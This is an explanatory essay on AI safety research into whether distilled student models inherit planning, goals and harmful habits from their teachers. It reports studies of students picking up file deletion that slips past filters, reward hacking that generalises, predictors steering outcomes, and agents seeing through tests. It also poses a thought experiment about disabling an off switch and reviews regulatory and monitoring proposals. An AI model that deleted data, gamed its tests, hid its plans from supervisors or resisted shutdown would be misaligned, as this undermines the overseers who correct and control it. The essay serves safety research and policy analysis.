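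The teacher's habit explains only part of the first difference. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, also became more destructive than the original model. When the agents could investigate before acting, the control student's increase disappeared, but the effect of the deleting teacher remained. The researchers also tested a habit of giving every user full access to a file, using a benchmark of real shell tasks. The effect was smaller, at 7.7 per cent compared with zero.

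The habit also passed from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student, which the two-weight model can't explain. Filtering may be part of the reason. The researchers warn that a filter can leave a pattern across the dataset that isn't visible in any single record. In one run, the filter kept only 64 of the 400 records. Tone may be another route, since *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which a teacher's sentiments passed between model families through ordinary instruction data, even after paraphrasing.

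### Narrow training with wider effects

A student can also generalize beyond what it copies. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on examples of insecure code made a model behave badly on many prompts unrelated to code. Training on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, can have a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to do this through reinforcement learning became more misaligned on other tests.

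The remedies in that study suggest that context matters. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting, reduced the spread. Training the model beforehand on documents meant to give it the same belief did not, even though it seemed to have adopted the belief when questioned.

The spread can also be hard to detect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* found that training on records of tool use made models misbehave more often when they acted as agents, but did not raise their scores on broad tests of misalignment. A developer who tested such a student only in conversation would have missed the change.

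None of these experiments shows a student inheriting a long-horizon goal. Dubiński and colleagues say they used skills, triggers and cheating as stand-ins because scheming and secret loyalties are hard to produce and measure reliably. A student can have a preference for a kind of action, such as deleting files, without predicting what the action will lead to.

A direct test would need two teachers that do routine work equally well, one with a goal for the next day and one with a goal for the next year. Researchers would record only tasks on which the two act alike and train a student on each set of records. They would then let both students give up something now for a later benefit, such as by disabling the switch, and vary how long the benefit takes to arrive. If only the student of the longer-term teacher did this, and only when the benefit arrived within its horizon, it would have inherited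 more than a habit.

### Training that rewards no influence on the future

Developers have had a reason to regard supervised prediction as relatively safe. A predictor's training loss depends on how well it matches existing data, so it cannot lower that loss by changing the world. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that an agent that imitates aligned people well enough should itself be aligned.

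Learned planning weakens this reasoning but doesn't make it false. The loss still doesn't reward the network for influencing the future, but the network may have learned to choose actions for their effects on the future, because its teacher chose them that way. This can happen even if the student neither aims to reduce its loss nor discovers a goal of its own.

A more speculative danger is that a predictor might choose its predictions for their effects. Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is 10 per cent, they stay fairly calm and the chance of a run is 10 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, they panic and the chance is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average log loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A predictor that planned to minimise its loss would therefore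 choose the second forecast, which makes a run almost certain.

Historical data can't show whether a network would influence events to make its forecasts come true, because no forecast made in training can change the past. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that such data also give a network no incentive to ignore its own effect on the world. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that the behaviour could therefore arise by generalisation, once developers deploy the model somewhere it knows it can affect the outcome. But as Cohen and Hutter object, training never rewards a network for modelling the effects of its own choices. A network that already plans has the ability to do this kind of modelling, but would still have to apply it to itself and adopt accuracy as its goal.

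Retraining is a more immediate concern. In an interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024, Michael Cohen distinguished the ability an imitator displays from the ability it uses internally. Predicting an essay may take more thought than writing it, but a good imitator produces only an ordinary essay. Cohen thought it plausible that training towards another objective could unlock the hidden ability, though he wasn't sure how easy that would be. If copying has already taught a student to plan, later reward training may only have to change the goal it plans towards.

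### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen and colleagues propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their definition of a long-term planning agent, as the host read it on the podcast, is an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

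The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, its developers would have to give it the chance. They could simulate that chance, but Cohen expects this to work only until an agent recognizes the simulation and behaves well to pass. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would then not show whether the agent was safe. He accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", and wants the ban relaxed once researchers know how to build those.

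Whether the definition covers a copying network depends largely on the word "designed". A model trained only to predict people is designed to predict, and Cohen would exempt models that are basically pure imitations of humans. He described the chatbots of 2024 as a hybrid. He would technically call them reinforcement learners, because developers had trained them on human feedback, but he thought their strength came from imitating text.

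It is unclear whether the wording covers a student that copies a long-term planner. Its developers could say they designed it to match recorded actions, and a regulator could reply that those actions are plans and that the developers wanted a system that produces them. A rule based on the finished network instead of the designers' intentions would require determining whether the network plans, which researchers still can't settle for Leela's chess network.

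The proposed measure of capability has a similar gap. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the resources used in training. He cites a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A student with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of a planner's records, would therefore need 4.8 × 10²² operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is about 200 times the student's total, and the student stays below it however much computation went into its teacher. To cover such a student, the rule would have to count the teacher's training too.

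Osogami's own objection is that training compute does not measure planning that happens after training. A modest model can become a capable planner by running a tree search or reasoning at length each time it acts. The computation used in action is also hard to measure, since agents can share results or store them for later. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very little risk, agents may take T.

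This rule would cover a copied planner without anyone looking inside it. But it treats an agent that files a thousand unrelated invoices like one that takes a thousand steps towards a single distant goal. It also assumes that each action is harmless in normal conditions, and the deleting agents give reason to doubt that.

Cohen concedes that a ban would catch some safe systems, because nobody can yet specify exactly which systems are dangerous. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a more gradual approach, with required tests, limits on measured agency that vary by field, insurance priced by agency, and an overall ceiling. This would preserve more of the benefits, but it relies on the kind of tests that Cohen expects a capable agent to see through.

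*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that explains its data and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. It could also act as a guardrail by flagging dangerous actions that agents propose. Much of what it would have to explain is the behaviour of people and agents who plan, so its developers would need to know whether it could model planning without becoming a planner.

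### Written plans and silent ones

Suppose that before acting, an agent that manages files writes that it will delete some old logs to free up space. A supervisor can read this and block the command. The supervisor can also change "delete" to "archive" and see whether the command changes, as the Sokoban researchers did when they replaced their student's predicted boards. If the agent still deletes the logs, the written plan was not controlling it. The text may also reveal the agent's horizon, for example if it includes what the space will be used for next month.

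If the plan exists only in activations, the supervisor has to find it first. Researchers could do this in the other Sokoban network because its memory is laid out like the board. In the chess network, later layers sometimes overrode the solution, so finding it wasn't enough. Nobody knows what format a language model would use for a plan to gain control of its own off switch.

Inspecting training records can miss traits that a student inherits. The deleting agents' records contained nothing objectionable, and neither the keyword filter nor a second language model that audited the records prevented the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* argues that the most worrying traits are those that nobody has thought to specify or test for.

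Looking inside the student can reveal more here than reading the text. Nief and colleagues switched their student's learned correction on and off at different words. Most of the liking for cats remained when the correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions, and the liking almost vanished when the correction was active everywhere except there. Reading the number sequences would not have shown this. However, the researchers knew which trait to look for and had the student's original weights for comparison.

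Distillation can also replace a written plan with one that is never written down. Osogami describes agents that work out a plan slowly and then retrain themselves to do similar tasks without planning again, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its own searches. If developers train a student on a teacher's actions but leave out the reasoning, the supervisor loses the text that explained those actions. Keeping the reasoning in the training records helps only if the student relies on it when choosing its own actions.
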